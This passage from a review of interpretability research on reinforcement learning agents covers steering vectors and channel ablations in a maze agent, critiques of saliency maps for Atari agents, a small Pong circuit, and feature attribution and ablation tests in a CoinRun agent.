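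On the starting square, subtracting the vector trivially reproduces the activations for a maze without cheese. This match isn't guaranteed once the agent has moved, but the subtraction still worked. In tests on 100 mazes, it greatly reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square. In many mazes, but not all, the agent acted exactly as if the cheese were gone. Random numbers of a similar size made its behaviour incoherent. The vector also works in other mazes, but only if their cheese is within about two squares of the original position, so subtracting it probably removes the signal for cheese at one location rather than weakening a general tendency to seek cheese. That would also explain why adding the vector has almost no effect, since the network already registers the cheese.

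Turner (2023), in *Maze-solving agents*, made a second vector by comparing a maze with a copy in which a corridor reaches the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the agent to the corner, even in mazes where it had stopped short before. The vector often worked in other mazes too, although one made from a small maze sent the agent to the middle of a larger one. Adding it together with the cheese vector produced both effects. The cheese vector also worked on sibling agents trained with the cheese placed in areas of different sizes, except for the agent trained with cheese that never moved, which ignores cheese.

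Nobody could explain why subtracting the top-right vector did not make the agent avoid the corner, or why adding 20 times the vector scrambled its behaviour. The vectors are good evidence that the network represents the cheese and the corner separately enough for researchers to change one without changing the other, but researchers can learn very little from them about what the network does with either.

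### An arrow on every square

In any one maze, only the agent's position changes during an episode. The walls and the cheese stay where they are, the network sees all of them, and it has no memory of earlier steps. Researchers can therefore place the agent on each open square in turn, run the network once, and record the probability of each action. Mini and colleagues draw the result as an arrow with the components

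$$x = \pi(\text{right}) - \pi(\text{left}), \qquad y = \pi(\text{up}) - \pi(\text{down})$$

Following the arrows from the starting square gives the agent's likely route. The largest mazes measure 25×25 squares, of which the generator leaves 337 open. Running the network 337 times, once for each open square, therefore shows how the agent would act anywhere in such a maze.

The route is only likely because the agent samples its actions. But the recorded probabilities also give the exact odds. If $p_t(s)$ is the chance that the agent is on square $s$ at step $t$, then

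$$p_{t+1}(s') = \sum_s p_t(s)\,\Pr(s \to s')$$

where $\Pr(s \to s')$ is the chance that the policy picks an action leading from $s$ to $s'$. Repeating this step by step, and stopping the agent wherever it meets the cheese, gives the chance that it finds the cheese before time runs out. The arrows alone don't contain enough information for this, since a very short arrow could mean that the agent will stand still or that it is equally likely to go left or right.

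This describes an episode almost completely, and in one respect it is better than the Sokoban account, which can't predict the order in which the agent pushes the boxes. But like a recording of an Atari game, it doesn't explain why the network does what it does. If someone removes a wall, the old arrows may be wrong, and the only way to get new ones is to run the network again on every square. Someone who knew how the network finds paths could work out the new arrows from the new maze.

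The method also depends on the maze being simple. In Sokoban, the boxes move and the network has memory, so the agent may need to act differently when it returns to the same square, which one arrow per square can't represent.

The arrows are more useful for testing explanations, because comparing the map before and after an edit shows how the edit changes the agent's behaviour throughout the maze, including on squares it would rarely visit.

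### Between the cheese and the next move

Later work has explained parts of the network before and after the eleven channels. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) inspected the activations of the early layers by eye. In the first layer they saw walls, paths and corners, but nothing that picked out the agent or the cheese. A little deeper they found channels that responded near the agent, but none for the cheese. The cheese channels come slightly later, so the cheese signal probably forms there. Trim and Grayston found the deeper layers too hard to interpret by eye.

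They also tested whether the agent simply prefers to go up. In a maze without cheese, it went up with a probability of more than 80%. But in another maze, where the path to the top-right corner began with a step left, it went left with a probability of 96%. The network evidently accounts for the walls when it heads for the corner, though this evidence comes from only two mazes chosen by hand.

At the other end of the network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy* (2023) found channels that amount to "go up", "go right" and so on. The study began with two mazes that differ by a single wall, so the route to the cheese leads up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer reacted strongly to the difference. In eight versions of these mazes, its activations summed to more than 35 when the route led up and less than 11 when it didn't.

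When the cheese was in its training area, a high total in channel 121 almost always meant that the cheese could be reached by going up, and the agent went up. When the cheese was elsewhere and the total was high, the agent still went up about 95% of the time, but this usually took it away from the cheese. The final layers seem to treat the signal the same way in both cases, so the mistake happens before the signal reaches them.

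The study then set channel 121 to zero for entire episodes in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The agent found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% before the edit. This whole-episode test shows that the channel pushes the agent upwards. It is weaker evidence about the channel's exact meaning, because going up is rarely useful in these mazes and any edit that discouraged upward movement might have helped.

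Researchers know roughly where the network registers the cheese and where it signals a direction, but nobody has traced how the layers in between combine information about the cheese and the walls to get that direction. This step finds the path, as the extension kernels do in the Sokoban network.

*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) found another case in which probes can read information that a network mostly doesn't act on. Probes trained to detect whether there was cheese in mazes without walls succeeded in every layer, and perfectly in most, wherever the agent was. But arrow maps of the agent's moves showed that the cheese hardly affected them unless it was nearby. Mazes without walls are very unlike those the agent trained on, so cheese may begin to matter at a different distance in ordinary mazes.

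Cheese channels may also be specific to agents with only one kind of thing to find. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* builds on Mini and colleagues' work and finds no specialised channels in an agent with several targets. Strongly negative activations mark the regions of interest, and they become much more positive as the agent collects things. Sparse autoencoders learned the same encoding, so the lack of specialised channels doesn't seem to result from how the network was examined.

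The newest work predicts an agent's goals without examining its internals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in 8×8 mazes, most of them on one object and then another. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. For about 90% of held-out pairs, they could predict which object an agent would choose more often by giving every object a score. An agent's first goal often still influenced it after training on the second. A model with only a few variables could also predict these preferences from the training history. Such a model may predict where an episode will end, but it doesn't describe the route or the computation behind it.

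### How much of an episode this explains

The account of the maze agent is strongest on interventions. Researchers have changed where the agent goes over whole episodes by editing one activation, one channel or one layer, and they could usually predict the effect. But the account doesn't explain why subtracting the top-right vector does nothing, so it is missing something about how the corner attracts the agent.

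The arrows predict routes very well, but only because they are taken from the network's own choices. The three distances predict the outcome moderately well but don't predict individual moves. Nobody has used the known channels to predict a full route through a new maze. Almost nothing in the account is derived from the weights. It consists of measurements on particular mazes, and nothing equivalent to the Sokoban kernels explains why the same mechanism should work in the next maze.

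Even so, the work does explain part of the network, although the agent takes pixels as input. The researchers found the cheese channels by eye, which was easier because the view never moves and the channels keep the rough layout of the picture.

The agent's lack of memory did not prevent a partial explanation either, and it makes the arrow maps possible. It is less clear whether the policy is truly reactive. One Sokoban network without memory turned out to hold a plan, and Bush and colleagues report preliminary evidence that another plans across its layers. The maze agent might do something similar between the cheese channels and the direction channels, or it might rely on cruder cues that happen to work in most mazes. If it is reactive, then researchers have partly explained a reactive policy.

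## Saliency maps of Atari agents

Researchers partly explained the maze agent by editing its activations. Those who study Atari agents have more often made saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of the screen affect an agent's output. They make these maps either by altering part of the picture or by tracing an output back to individual pixels. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most experiments with saliency maps on reinforcement learning agents used Atari games. The main studies appeared between 2018 and 2021 and examined small networks typical of that time, so they don't show how much researchers could explain today.

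### Blurring one patch at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur a small patch of the current frame, run the network again and measure how much its output changes. Covering the patch with a solid block, though simpler, would add edges and colour that the network might react to.

For a patch centred on pixel $(i,j)$ of frame $I_t$, the altered frame is

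$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

$A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and $M(i,j)$ is a mask with its highest values at the chosen pixel, fading to almost nothing about 15 pixels away. The altered frame therefore matches the original except around $(i,j)$, where the blurred copy shows through. The saliency of that spot is

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

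Here $\pi_u$ is the list of scores, one per action, that the network converts into probabilities. $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames up to time $t$, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with only the latest frame altered. If a blur raises the score for "up" by 2 and lowers the score for "down" by 1, the saliency is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. A similar formula gives a second map for the value function. Greydanus and colleagues tested every fifth pixel in each direction, so one map of an 80×80 frame takes 256 extra runs of the network.

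Their agents had four convolutional layers followed by an LSTM, which let them remember more than the last few frames. The researchers made videos of the maps over three episodes and looked for strategies.

### Strategies in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout

The Pong agent won more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the built-in opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, Greydanus and colleagues had thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. In the maps, the agent's own paddle was almost the only salient object as the ball approached, and after the shot almost all the saliency was on the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that works because the game is deterministic, and had overfitted to one opponent.

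That may be right, and some Atari agents can play while ignoring their observations, but the maps are weak evidence for it. The blur affects only the latest frame, and the LSTM still holds whatever it stored about the ball from earlier frames. An agent that had already predicted the ball's path would therefore produce the same map as one that never used the ball. Moving the ball or changing the opponent would distinguish these two agents.

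In Space Invaders, the policy map highlighted one alien before the agent shot at it, and the value map then highlighted the same alien as the reward approached. Greydanus and colleagues took this as evidence that the agent was aiming rather than firing into the group. In Breakout, strong agents often knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces around behind it. The far left of the wall suddenly became salient in the value map and stayed that way for about 70 frames, which the researchers described as the agent entering a "tunneling mode". They had expected possible tunnel sites to be salient from early in the game.

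The researchers also made saliency maps of agents that played badly. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents seemed to track the corridors they had cleared but not the ghosts. So the researchers checked the rewards and noticed that the agent received zero, not a penalty, when a ghost caught it.

### Heatmaps of Breakout and Pinball

Another way to make a map is to start from the output and work backwards. Layer-wise relevance propagation takes the network's output and divides it among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this until every pixel has a share. The shares add up to the original output:

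$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used heatmaps to study DQN agents. Their Video Pinball agent never used the flippers and instead nudged the table, gently enough to avoid a tilt penalty. It sent the ball through one switch four times to earn an extra ball, then moved it to another switch and scored there indefinitely. The nudging was visible during play, but the heatmaps gave the flippers no relevance, which made it clearer that they played no part in the agent's choices.

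The Breakout results are more systematic. Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six networks, saved each one 200 times during training, and computed heatmaps for all of them on the same frames. For each object they calculated

$$r = \frac{\text{relevance on object}}{\text{relevance in frame}} \times \frac{\text{area of frame}}{\text{area of object}}$$

so that a value above 1 means the object received more than its share for its size. The ball became relevant first, then the paddle. After about 40 of the 200 training periods the networks started trying to build tunnels, and the relevance of the tunnel area rose until about the 80th. A smaller network, which never learned to tunnel and never reached human scores, showed no such rise. A match between maps and behaviour across several networks is better evidence than one striking picture.

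The result depends on the method, though. Lapuschkin and colleagues also made maps of the same networks from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel. These maps did not highlight the tunnel or show the change of strategy. The researchers regard relevance propagation as the clearer method, and it may be, but its agreement with a strategy they already knew about does not establish that.

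They also come closer to explaining a stretch of an episode when they describe a failure in Breakout. Late in a game, the agent misses the ball while moving right, and the paddle ends up half hidden at the edge of the screen. The agent keeps choosing "right", but the paddle can't go any further, so the picture stops changing. The network receives only the last four frames, so it must then choose the same action forever and never presses the button that launches a new ball. During training, one action in ten was random, which eventually freed the agent. The heatmaps show the paddle losing relevance as the deadlock begins, but the architecture and the rules of the game explain why it lasts. Why the network prefers "right" in the first place remains unknown.

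### Looking for features inside the networks

Researchers also studied Atari agents without saliency maps. In *An Atari Model Zoo*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) released agents trained with seven algorithms on 55 games, along with tools for inspecting them. In one agent that plays the submarine game Seaquest, they found a neuron in the third convolutional layer that tracked the submarine. To check this, they collected the image patches that activated the neuron most, which did contain submarines. In another Seaquest agent, a first-layer filter responded to blinking objects, including the oxygen meter when it runs low.

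They also tried feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and adjusts the picture until a chosen neuron responds as strongly as possible. If the neuron stands for something recognisable, the picture should resemble it. The picture for an output neuron of Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, contained shapes like a submarine and the seabed, but the pictures for the outputs of an ordinary DQN were not interpretable. Results on hidden neurons were also mixed, and the technique later failed on a CoinRun agent.

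The submarine neuron resembles channel 55 in the maze agent, but Such and colleagues did not report editing the neuron to see whether the Atari agent's behaviour changed. Their work therefore shows that the network registers the submarine's position, but not how the network uses it.

### Putting the claims to the test

By 2019, researchers routinely used saliency maps to explain Atari agents' behaviour. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) identified 11 papers, from a set of 90, that used the maps to support claims about how agents behave. They found 46 such claims. All 46 treated bright regions as the agent's focus, and 40 also proposed what the agent had learned. Only three were supported by additional experimental evidence, which in one case consisted of more saliency maps. Some claims were hard to test, such as one that an agent "misunderstood" a diver as an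 enemy.

Part of the problem is that a blur produces a picture the game could never show, so the network's response to it may have little to do with normal play. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the state of the game and had the game render the new picture, using Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games in which researchers can move any object. They also suggested a standard form for claims: if an object is salient, the agent has learned a particular representation, which leads to a particular behaviour. Claims in this form imply what should happen to the map when the object moves.

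They tested three claims, using three kinds of saliency map on agents without recurrent memory.

The first was that a Breakout agent identifies a partly complete tunnel and aims at it. If so, the bright patch should follow the tunnel when the bricks shift sideways. The patch grew fainter when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the pattern, and neither did reflecting the whole scene. The brightness therefore depended heavily on where the tunnel was, not just on whether there was one.

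The second claim was about Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Perhaps the agent used the score to track where it was on its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant. The score therefore affects how the agent plays, but its saliency does not show which changes to the score will reduce the reward.

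The third claim was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies, because enemies seemed brighter when they were close. Over 1,000 frames, only one of five enemies was significantly brighter when it was close, and another was significantly brighter when it was far away. Atrey and colleagues summarise this as no correlation, which is a little too strong. Their intervention, in which they moved the enemies, is more convincing because the correlations all lay between −0.063 and 0.039 and none was significant.

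Two of these three tests measure how the map changes, not what the agent does. In Breakout, the researchers did not report whether the agent sent the ball towards the shifted tunnel. It might have done so without producing a matching map, or it might have learned to aim at tunnels only on one side. The agents also differed from those of Greydanus and colleagues, which had memory. Inferring a strategy from a bright region of the map clearly failed, but some of the strategies could still be real.

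### Whether the maps depend on the network

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) asked whether the bright pixels in a saliency map are the ones that affect the agent's output. They compared five methods on DQN agents for Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 states from each game.

One test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a lot after this. Maps from the method of Greydanus and colleagues changed relatively little when the output layer was randomized, although this layer most directly influences the action.

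This happens because the formula adds up changes in the scores of all actions. If a blur raises every score by 1, the agent's preferences among the actions don't change, but with six actions the saliency is 3. When Huber and colleagues counted only the chosen action, the maps became much more dependent on the learned weights.

In the other test, they started with a completely covered frame and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, beginning with those the map ranked highest. If the ranking is good, the network's output for its original action should recover quickly. They measured the recovery in two ways, because a DQN's output for an action combines how promising the situation is with how much better that action is than the others.

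No method did well on every test. SARFA was best at finding pixels that mattered for the choice of action, while blacking out patches was best at finding those that mattered for the value of the situation. The results also depended on how the researchers covered the picture. When they covered it with random noise and measured the choice of action, random maps scored slightly higher than every method in Frostbite and Space Invaders. Different settings improved some of the methods on this test, but those methods then scored about the same as random maps when the covering was black. A map made by blacking out patches therefore mostly shows how the agent reacts to having parts of the picture blacked out.

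### What even a perfect map leaves out

Better methods could fix some of these faults. But even a map that ranked every pixel correctly would be far from explaining an episode, because it would show only which pixels one output is sensitive to, not how the network uses the information in them.

Two Breakout agents could have the same network, except that the outputs for "left" and "right" are swapped in one of them. One agent would follow the ball and the other would move away from it. Their saliency maps would still be identical on the same sequence of frames, because the maps sum over all actions and swapping two terms doesn't change the total. The maps would also be identical if they counted only the chosen action, because its score is the same in both networks.

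A saliency map also covers only one forward pass, so it may not show information that the network stores for later. It can miss information that is available from more than one source. If the network can get the ball's position from either the current frame or memory, blurring the frame may barely change the output, even though the network needs that position.

Greydanus and colleagues tried to measure memory. They shrank the LSTM's stored activations by 1% and recorded how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They point out that the agent may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. The test also does not show what the memory contains. The Sokoban network's plan is in the same kind of activations. A saliency map of that network would probably highlight the boxes and targets, which matter to any good player,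 without revealing the route between them.

### Finding flawed agents

People who use saliency maps can reply that the maps were never meant to be complete explanations. Greydanus and colleagues wrote that researchers would need many techniques, and Atrey and colleagues recommend the maps for exploration. On this view, a map is worth making if it suggests a testable hypothesis or draws attention to an agent that is succeeding for the wrong reason.

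Good evidence supports this more modest use. Greydanus and colleagues trained two sets of agents with a row of "hint" pixels added to the screen. For one set, the pixels encoded the move an expert agent would make, and for the other they were random. Both sets reached human-level scores, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference, because the agents trained with real hints relied on them.

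They then showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one from each set, and asked which had the more robust strategy. From the plain videos, 11 students chose the agent that wasn't using hints and 15 chose the one that was. With saliency maps added to the same videos, 18 chose correctly and 8 chose wrongly. The other five couldn't tell either time. Since everyone saw the plain videos first, some of the improvement could have come from a second viewing, and 13 students still did not give the right answer. Hint pixels are also an easy case, because they occupy a fixed place where nothing in the game happens.

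Lapuschkin and colleagues give an example of the full procedure, though with an image classifier and not an Atari agent. Heatmaps suggested that the classifier recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of many horse photographs. The researchers confirmed this with an experiment. When they cut out the tag, the classifier's confidence fell sharply, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the answer changed to "horse". Very few of the claims about Atari agents were tested by experiment.

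### Attribution and circuits since 2025

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) takes some of this criticism into account. Beylier and colleagues add up the relevance of all the pixels in each object, average it over a fixed set of frames, and follow the totals through training. They compare agents trained in different ways, repeat the main results with other saliency methods, and check the totals against behaviour, for instance by changing the colours of the bricks in Breakout. They found that agents trained with different algorithms relied on different objects, and that these patterns went along with measurable differences in behaviour. This is a considerable improvement on interpreting a few frames by eye. However, the totals don't show how an agent computes an action, and Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that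 the totals alone cannot establish that the policy uses a feature.

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, address the lack of a known right answer. They rebuilt the Atari console as software that gradients can pass through, and it exactly reproduces the memory and screen of all 64 supported games. Researchers could apply an attribution method to this software to find which byte of memory a pixel depends on, then check the result against the machine's known workings. So far they have demonstrated this only on the path from the joystick to the screen. The test also doesn't explain any agent, and a method that works on a console's program might not work on a neural network.

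*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) comes closer to a circuit-level account of a Pong agent. Norton trained agents whose convolutional layers kept their random starting weights, so only the later layers learned. The convolutional layers turn the screen into 3,136 numbers, which feed a layer of 64 neurons. In one agent, only three of the 64 remained active, and it still won by about 19 points out of a possible 21. In similar agents, removing the active neurons reduced the score to −21, while keeping only those neurons preserved nearly all of the original score.

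The activations of two of the three neurons differed clearly depending on whether the agent moved up, moved down or stayed still. The third neuron's activation barely differed between the actions, but removing it cut the score from 19.4 to 7.4. Norton describes it as a value neuron because its activation correlates with the network's value estimate.

That label is doubtful. The correlation is 0.516, barely higher than the 0.513 for one of the two action neurons. The value estimate plays no part in choosing actions after training, so a neuron that mattered only for value could be removed without affecting play. This neuron must influence the policy somehow, perhaps only in combination with the other two. Norton also reports that the three neurons together predict the value estimate almost perfectly, but this is expected because nearly everything that reaches the value output must pass through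 them.

The circuit may also be small for reasons that have little to do with Pong. In *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026), Norton describes first taking the number of active neurons as a measure of a game's complexity, then withdrawing that conclusion. Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that never changes, and passing it through random layers leaves many of the next layer's neurons permanently off. Subtracting the average screen from every frame raised the number of active neurons from 3–6 to 59–63 and let the agents learn much faster. Pong agents with ordinary, fully trained convolutional layers used 58–64 neurons in the same layer.

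The three-neuron agent is a partial exception to the contrast with Sokoban, because it plays from pixels and edits to single neurons have large effects on whole games. But Norton does not trace how the positions of the ball and paddles determine the three activations, or how the next layer combines them into a move. In the Sokoban network, the kernels explain the corresponding steps.

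## Feature studies of the CoinRun agent

In 2020, researchers found features for coins, buzzsaws and enemies inside an agent that plays CoinRun. Most people who made saliency maps of Atari agents went no further, but the CoinRun researchers tested their labels by editing the network's weights and counting what killed the agent over 10,000 levels. Their account covers how the network detects objects on the screen, but how it uses them to decide when to jump is still mostly unknown.

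### A network designed for inspection

In CoinRun, the agent moves from left to right, past buzzsaws, moving enemies and lava pits, to reach a coin at the far end of the level. The team gave their agent one 64×64 frame at a time and no memory, so that they would never have to interpret several frames at once. They used the original version of the game, which paints two squares in the corner of the frame to show the agent's speed, so the network could get the speed without comparing frames.

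They also simplified the network by cutting the standard design's 12 convolutional layers to five. These are followed by three dense layers, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer before. Of all their changes, having fewer convolutional layers seemed to help most. It concentrated the object features in the third layer, which has 32 channels, instead of spreading them over several layers and mixing them with less readable ones. After about 2 billion training steps, the agent failed fewer than one level in 100.

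The network outputs a score for each of nine actions, three of which do nothing, and a value estimate. The only reward is a fixed bonus for getting the coin, discounted by a factor of 0.999 for each step of delay. The value estimate is therefore roughly the chance of getting the coin, discounted for the time it will take. A value of 0.95 could mean that the agent is certain to reach a coin about 50 steps away, or that it is next to the coin but has a 5% chance of dying first.

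### Dividing the value among objects

Instead of dividing credit for the value estimate among pixels, the team divided it among the activations of the third layer, where a single activation can already stand for a buzzsaw in a particular place. Their method is called integrated gradients. If $A(x)$ is the layer's activations for a frame $x$, and $F$ is the rest of the network up to the value output, the attribution is

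$$A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha$$

The integral scales the whole layer's activations from zero to their real values and averages the gradient along the way. The team approximated it with ten steps.

Averaging the gradient along the path captures effects that the gradient at the end alone can miss. Suppose the value estimate rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat, and that the activation is 2 in the current frame. The gradient there is zero, so it would give the activation no credit, although removing the activation would lower the value by 1. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the activation gives a credit of 1, which matches the drop in value. In general, the credits add up to exactly $F(A(x)) - F(0)$, the difference between the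 value estimate and what the network would output if all the layer's activations were zero.

With 32 channels at every position, this is still too many numbers to look at. The team reduced them with non-negative matrix factorisation. They collected attributions from a few thousand frames in a matrix $M$, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel, and approximated it as

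$$M \approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a fixed mixture of channels, which the team treated as one feature, and $W$ gives the strength of each feature at each position. The method needs non-negative numbers, so they put the positive and negative attributions in separate rows. Most mixtures consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the factorisation mainly picked out the channels that mattered most for the value.

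The researchers labelled features by looking at the patches of screen that activated them most strongly. Different features responded to coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left, and the ends of platforms or corners of boxes. The researchers then gave each feature a colour and replayed whole episodes with the colours drawn over the screen, showing positive attributions on one copy and negative ones on another.

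The features respond to more than their labels describe. The coin feature also responds to the white speed square that appears when the agent runs right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the frame, so the network can use the same channel for both without confusion. All the strongest examples for the feature labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" contained buzzsaws, but the team's lead researcher later pointed out that the feature often responds to platforms without them.

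Playing back episodes helped the team find mistakes. In one episode, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, activated the coin feature. In another, it dropped from 94% to 85% when the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to change what the agent did, which hints that explaining the value estimate and explaining the behaviour are different tasks.

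### Making the agent blind to buzzsaws

If a feature really detects buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent run into them. Let $v$ be the feature's mixture of channels. The team multiplied the weights of the next layer by

$$P = I - \frac{vv^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

which removes the part of the activations that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. As $v$ was nearly a single channel, this is close to disconnecting that channel from the next layer. They did the same for enemies moving left and tested each network on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by what it hit.

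| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The first edit made buzzsaw deaths about 34 times as common and hardly affected deaths from other causes. This is much better evidence than a bright patch on a heatmap, since the team changed the weights, predicted a specific kind of failure and measured it over complete episodes. The second edit's effect was a little less specific. Deaths from enemies moving right rose from 12 levels to 97, though the team note that an agent might miss an enemy moving left and then collide with it after it turns.

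The last row is the most informative because it shows that the unedited agent failed 32.20% of levels when the team made the buzzsaws invisible. Removing the feature raised the failure rate from 0.37% to only 12.76%, about 39% of the way to not seeing buzzsaws at all. Without the last row, that increase could easily have looked like complete blindness to buzzsaws. Repeating the procedure got the team to about 50% before the agent's other abilities began to suffer, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that they had not identified. They report no such comparison for enemies, so it's unclear how much of the network's enemy detection they found.

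The way the features were chosen may be part of the reason. The factorisation ranks channels by their effect on the value estimate. A detector that makes the agent jump but barely changes its estimate of success would get little attribution and might never appear in the interface. This is a guess, but running the same factorisation on attributions to the action scores could test it.

### Why feature visualisation gave clouds of colour

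The team also tried feature visualisation, which adjusts an image to excite a chosen neuron and had given mixed results on Atari agents. In image classifiers trained on photographs, this method can produce recognisable shapes. In the CoinRun network, it produced featureless clouds of colour at every layer they show except the first, even for channels that clearly responded most strongly to coins or buzzsaws in real game frames.

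They think this happens because CoinRun requires very little vision. The game has only a handful of sprites, so a network can recognise a buzzsaw from the arrangement of a few pixels. In one frame, ten combinations of position and channel accounted for more than 80% of the attribution, which fits this idea. Such a shortcut works on pictures from the game, but the optimisation can search among all possible 64×64 images, and training didn't determine how the shortcut should respond to most of them.

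The team tried to fix the method by shifting the image randomly between steps, penalising extreme colours, optimising for other targets, and retraining the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated sprites and added noise. None of this noticeably improved the pictures. The failure is little evidence that the network lacks recognisable features, since the team found them by searching real frames. But it left the team with only a limited number of examples of each feature, so a label can miss a second function, such as detecting the speed square.

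### Do varied levels make features readable?

The team noticed that the interpretable features were at the same level of abstraction as the game's randomness. CoinRun randomises where objects go, but it always uses the same few sprites and simple rules. The network's early layers seemed to contain memorised colour patterns, the third layer objects, and the later layers mixtures that were hard to decipher. This led the team to propose the diversity hypothesis, that interpretable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is varied enough at that level.

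The reasoning behind "only if" is that a network trained on a few levels can memorise them without learning general features. The "if" is less strict, because a feature also has to be useful for the task.

To test the hypothesis, they chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two networks for each. Two researchers then judged how many features in each network were interpretable, without being told how many levels it had trained on. In the table, each figure for levels completed is the average of two networks, and each figure for interpretable features is the average of four judgements, two per network.

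| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their own training levels. In one network trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly through the episode, as though the network had memorised how many steps were left. Its features also responded to irrelevant background objects.

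The trend is large, but the measurements are rough. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, the first researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the second 8.75%. The blinding was weak, because the judges could see the value estimate over time and could recognise a network that had memorised its levels by its smooth curve. They also stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. The team called the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

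Another problem with the scoring is that it partly measured generalisation. One criterion was whether the attributions made sense, and judges marked a network down if a feature gave weight to background objects. But networks memorise levels by relying on the background, so the interpretability scores were to some extent bound to rise with generalisation. The table gives some evidence that the result is not purely circular, since performance on unseen levels improved from 63% to 74% between 100 and 1,000 training levels while the interpretability scores did not improve.

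Random sprites did not produce better visualisations, which also counts against a simple version of the hypothesis. The team suggest that diversity may have to be measured relative to what the task requires.

If the hypothesis is roughly right, features in Atari agents are hard to read partly because an Atari game starts from the same state every time. The hypothesis explains the contrast with Sokoban much less well. The Sokoban networks, the maze agent and the CoinRun agent all trained on very large numbers of levels and have readable features, but researchers have come close to explaining whole episodes only for the Sokoban networks. Varied levels may therefore be necessary for explaining whole episodes, but they aren't sufficient.

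The hypothesis is also a reason to be wary of studies that train on very few levels. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) compared heatmaps of five CoinRun agents, each trained for a million steps on 10 levels, and found that an agent rewarded for curiosity gradually focused on platform edges and collectible objects. With so few levels, the agent could have memorised those edges as landmarks. To compare how well the agents represent the game, Pandev trained a separate network on the frames each agent had visited, so the results describe where the agents went rather than their internal representations.

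### What the agent can't see

CoinRun shows only a window around the agent, which could plausibly make its behaviour hard to explain. The window does cause failures. In one that the team analysed, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw and hid it while the agent was in mid-air. The agent drifted too far right and couldn't avoid the buzzsaw by the time it reappeared. In another, the platform the agent was jumping to moved out of the bottom of the frame during the jump, and the agent fell short. An agent with memory could have remembered the buzzsaw or the platform.

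The team picked these failures by hand, but the explanations are convincing. They're also fairly easy to find because the agent has no memory, so the reason for each action must be in the current frame, the weights or the random sampling of the action. The CoinRun team never had to work out what the network had stored ten moves earlier, as someone studying a Sokoban network does. They also didn't have to discover how the network estimates the agent's speed, since the game supplied it.

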